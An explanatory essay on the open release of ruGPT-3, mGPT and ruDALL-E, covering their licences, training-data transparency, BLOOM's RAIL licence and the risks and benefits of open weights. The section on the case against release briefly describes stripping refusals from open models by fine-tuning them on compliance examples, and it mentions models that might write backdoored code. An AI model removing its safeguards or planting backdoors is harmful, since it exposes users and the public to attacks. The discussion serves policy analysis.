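*A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023) describes ruGPT-3 and ten other models. *mGPT* (Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2022) covers the multilingual model. The main source for ruDALL-E is Sber AI's model card (the short description that developers publish with a model), *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)*.

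| Model | Date | Parameters | Languages | Licence | Weights | Code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3 | 2021 | 125, 355 and 760 million | Russian, some English | MIT or Apache 2.0 | All three sizes | Public repository | Sources named, no full release announced |
| ruDALL-E | 2021 | 1.3 and 12 billion | Russian | Apache 2.0 | Smaller version | Generation and fine-tuning | Only the quantity given |
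| mGPT | 2022 | 1.3 and 13 billion | 61 | MIT | Both sizes | Evaluation; training code unclear | Sources and filters described, no full release announced |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are ordinary software licences that let people use, change and sell what they cover, provided they keep the copyright notice. It isn't always clear which one applies. Zmitrovich and colleagues give ruGPT-3's licence as MIT, but the Ecosyste.ms directory lists its code under Apache 2.0. It also lists mGPT's licence as "other", although Shliazhko and colleagues put both the code and the models under MIT. Code and weights can have different licences. Since MIT and Apache 2.0 are both permissive, the confusion would matter more to companies than to students.

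Sber's developers uploaded the weights of Malevich, the smaller version of ruDALL-E, on 1 November 2021, according to the file history of ai-forever's *rudalle-Malevich* (2021). The download list in PyPI's *ruDALL-E* still marks the larger version, Kandinsky, as "soon". The developers last changed the code about three years ago, according to Ecosyste.ms.

### What outsiders can check

ruGPT-3 is the easiest of the three to trace, partly because of the pirated books. Zmitrovich and colleagues named the sources of its 450 gigabytes of text: Wikipedia, news from Taiga and three Russian news outlets, poetry from Taiga, books from Librusec, and web pages from C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. They fetched the books through corus, a public tool for downloading Russian corpora. A novelist can therefore get the same Librusec collection and search it, but can't see whether the team dropped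 any books before training.

People who write language tests often take sentences from news sites and other web pages, and ruGPT-3 was trained on text from the same kinds of sources. Without the exact training files, an outsider can't tell whether the model was trained on the text behind a test question.

Shliazhko and colleagues described more fully how they prepared mGPT's training data. They took C4 and the 1 November 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and removed exact duplicates. They discarded texts that compressed unusually well, which tend to be repetitive, or unusually badly, which tend to be fragments of code. Then they trained a program to tell Wikipedia articles from web pages and used it to separate good documents from bad. Another team could follow most of these steps, but would need that program and the final clean-up rules to reproduce the same 600 gigabytes.

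The missing files matter most for the smallest languages. The mGPT team used the same filters for every language because it lacked the linguistic expertise to adapt them, and it suspected that its text in the smallest languages covered only a few encyclopaedic topics. A Tuvan speaker who has only the weights can see that the model writes bad Tuvan but can't tell why. With the files, the speaker could soon spot garbled or mislabelled pages.

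ruDALL-E is the hardest to trace. Sber AI put the training data at 120 million pairs of pictures and captions and named no sources. One advantage it advertised was a limitless supply of "license-free illustrations". An illustrator who wonders whether Sber had licences for the pictures behind that supply has nothing to search.

Even with complete data, few outsiders could repeat the training. Training the two versions of ruDALL-E took 24,256 GPU-days, or 66 years on a single graphics processor. But Malevich can run on a graphics card with 3.5 gigabytes of memory, so for most people the weights are far more useful than the training code.

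### Why the teams released them

Zmitrovich and colleagues argued that open weights let others speed up research and build products, and that Russian needed its own models because most developers worked on English. Shliazhko and colleagues also wanted to cover the languages of other former Soviet states and of Russia's smaller peoples, such as Buryat, Kalmyk and Yakut.

Sber's Sergei Markov said in Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E* that OpenAI had shown stunning but hand-picked pictures from its original DALL-E, whereas Sber offered the code and weights. Anyone could therefore see ruDALL-E's failures as well as its successes.

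Researchers used one another's weights in the same way. Shliazhko and colleagues reran XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, to compare it with mGPT. They matched or slightly beat some of the published scores but could not reproduce others, and suspected that differently translated prompts were the cause. BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, later ran its own tests on mGPT. Shliazhko and colleagues called mGPT's results comparable to those of much larger models. That description is generous, because Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, named four models that did well above chance on two of the tasks, and mGPT was not one of them. On the other tasks, even the large models' average scores were close to chance.

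The evidence on neglected languages is encouraging but limited. After the first release, the mGPT team trained 23 more versions, each on a single language, with texts that other researchers helped to collect, including some from the Eastern Armenian National Corpus. The extra training improved the models' predictions, but the original team did it on a large company's computers, so it doesn't show that a university in Tuva could do the same alone. The weights did help outsiders in a 2022 competition on grammar in nine languages, where an independent group won one of the three tasks with a system built on mGPT.

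These are the teams' reasons, and Shavrina's share in them varies. Shavrina is the last of six authors on the mGPT paper, a place that often goes to the person who directed the work, but eleventh of thirteen on the ruGPT-3 paper. The mGPT paper is therefore the closest thing to Shavrina's own case for open weights, made while Shavrina was working for Sber and AIRI. There is no known dated statement by Shavrina, in Russian or English, on open weights in general, closed laboratories or regulation, though a recorded talk or podcast may well contain one.

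Meta, Shavrina's later employer, has been much more vocal. In the summer of 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published essays urging the removal of hurdles to American open models. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes the essays as part of a coordinated campaign, at a time when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally kept the weights of their best models private. These are Meta's views, not necessarily Shavrina's.

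### BLOOM and its licence

BLOOM was a much larger attempt to open up language models. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, which ran on a French public supercomputer. Le Scao and colleagues list Shavrina among several dozen people who worked on evaluation and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. There is no sign that Shavrina helped choose the licence.

The project's founders objected that rich organisations built most large models and often kept them from the public. They trained BLOOM on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, then released the code under Apache 2.0. They wrote a new licence for the weights, the first BigScience RAIL (Responsible AI License). It lets people download, modify and share the model free of charge but has 13 restrictions on use, including a ban on using the model for medical advice. The restrictions also cover models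 made by fine-tuning BLOOM or training on its output.

BLOOM's licence restricts how the model can be used, which conflicts with the Open Source Initiative's first freedom, to use a system for any purpose. Where medical law allows it, a clinic can use an open-source program to advise patients, but BLOOM's licence forbids this. BigCode, a related project for models that write code, adopted similar terms and acknowledged in *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* that its licence was not open source.

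BigScience answered that the model was still open in the sense that people could get it and pass it on. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post about a more general version of the license, explains that the project added "Open" to the name because users kept asking about this and "RAIL" had failed to convey free access. This answer covers only access, so it doesn't address the objection that the author of a tool should have no say in what others do with it.

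Some objections were more practical. When yjernite invited comments on behalf of BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one user raised serious concerns about a clause that forbids people to publish BLOOM's output in any context without a clear notice that a machine wrote it. Read literally, the clause would require a novelist to include such a notice even if BLOOM had finished only one sentence.

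BigScience explained in BLOOM's licence that it wanted to protect people from inappropriate uses without imposing its values on users. It has little power to prevent those uses, because a propagandist can run BLOOM on a private machine where nobody will notice. The restrictions are more useful against a company that openly sells a forbidden service, because the licensor can identify it and sue. They can also put off careful users, such as a hospital that reads the licence and looks for another model.

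The open-source label also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of the required documentation, though their developers must still publish a summary of the training content. A developer whose licence restricts use therefore has a practical reason to care whether that licence counts as open source. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) compares the Act with American and Chinese rules.

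### Independence from foreign providers

A foreign company that offers a closed model can cut off its Russian customers, raise its prices or read what they send. Slides from a Russian talk, aimclub's *Open source LLMs*, open with the similar worries that monopolies are bad and that OpenAI in effect has access to its users' data. In July 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sber, argued for open source on national grounds in AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026). The alliance, an association of Russian technology companies, was relying on open source to give developers and businesses large Russian models so they would not need foreign ones.

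Sber has released part of its GigaChat family. *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* (Hipolito, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the company published the weights of GigaChat Ultra Preview and the smaller GigaChat Lightning under an open-source licence, along with models for speech, images and video. A Telegram post, *Sber has released two open-source MoE models*, reports a later 3.1 version of both. An MoE (mixture-of-experts) model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computation to run. Many Russian companies build on Chinese open models, but Sber chose to build GigaChat from scratch, a choice that Anton Frolov, its head of generative AI development, discussed with TNGlobal.

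A group of Russian developers also started from foreign weights when they built the Vikhr family of models. They took a model from the French company Mistral, changed its tokenizer to split Russian words into fewer pieces, and continued training it on Russian text. They could not have done this with a closed model, and training a model from scratch would have cost far more.

Downloading the weights removes those risks, but a company that does so still depends on the original developer for the next version and can't fully inspect the current one. In a blog post about Chinese models, Willison argues that without the training data, nobody can rule out that a model would write code containing a backdoor, a hidden way in for attackers. The same doubt applies to a Russian model with private training data. Turing Post compared five well-known open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, and found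 that only OLMo 3 came with its training pipeline as well as its code and weights.

Someone also has to pay for the next version of an open model. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points out that training costs far more, in hardware and energy, than traditional open-source projects do. If Chinese developers trained their models on the output of closed ones, as some people claim, the closed companies in effect paid part of the cost. Artzi also suspects that Chinese industrial policy plays a role, but stresses that this is hard to know. A Russian company that builds on these models is relying on their funders to continue.

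### The case against release

A developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model that day, but with open weights, the developer can only publish a corrected version and ask people to delete the old one. Developers can lose control of weights even when they share them with a limited group. Meta gave the first LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights leaked online within weeks.

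Safeguards are also easier to remove from open models. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals. Someone with the weights can fine-tune it again on examples of compliance, often at little cost, and remove most of the refusals. A company can also run filters around a closed model and suspend an attacker's account, but an attacker who runs an open model privately can leave out the filters and has no account to suspend.

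Shliazhko and colleagues accepted that people could use mGPT for propaganda in all its languages, but argued that programs for detecting machine-written text could reduce the harm. That was optimistic, since detectors make mistakes and a propagandist can rewrite the output. A better defence of releasing mGPT is that it was weak and, like the largest ruGPT-3, offered a propagandist little that a hired writer could not supply. mGPT did little better than guesswork at recognising hate speech, and the largest ruGPT-3 scored 50.5 on Russian SuperGLUE, against 81.1 for people.

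That argument gets weaker as models improve. In Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, Seger, an AI governance researcher, says that open weights help safety researchers, but that the harms of releasing the most capable models might outweigh the benefits. By contrast, *Open it up*, a 2026 Artifacts interview with Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, presents open technologies as critical to safety. At the time, several companies had just formed an alliance to share open AI tools for defence. Defenders do benefit from models they can adapt and run on private systems, but they can also get help from closed models, and they need time to fix the weaknesses attackers find.

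How much time they have depends on the gap between open and closed models. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years. Nathan Lambert, who works on OLMo, told Turing Post that open models matter for experiments even while they trail. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, discussed what it would take for an open model to match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Somebody would have to release the weights, and an attacker would need software that lets the model use tools and enough computing power to run it. Lambert roughly estimated that the leading closed models of the time had 3 to 5 trillion parameters and the largest open ones about 1 trillion.

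The need for computing power would stop many amateurs, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. The short gap also weakens the case for keeping any one model closed forever, because a rival may soon release something similar, but it strengthens the case for delaying release. If a developer holds back a model that can find serious software flaws, defenders can use the months before release to fix them, and researchers still get the weights afterwards. Delaying ruGPT-3 or mGPT would have achieved almost nothing, and it would have kept the weights from the people working on Russian, Armenian and Tuvan.
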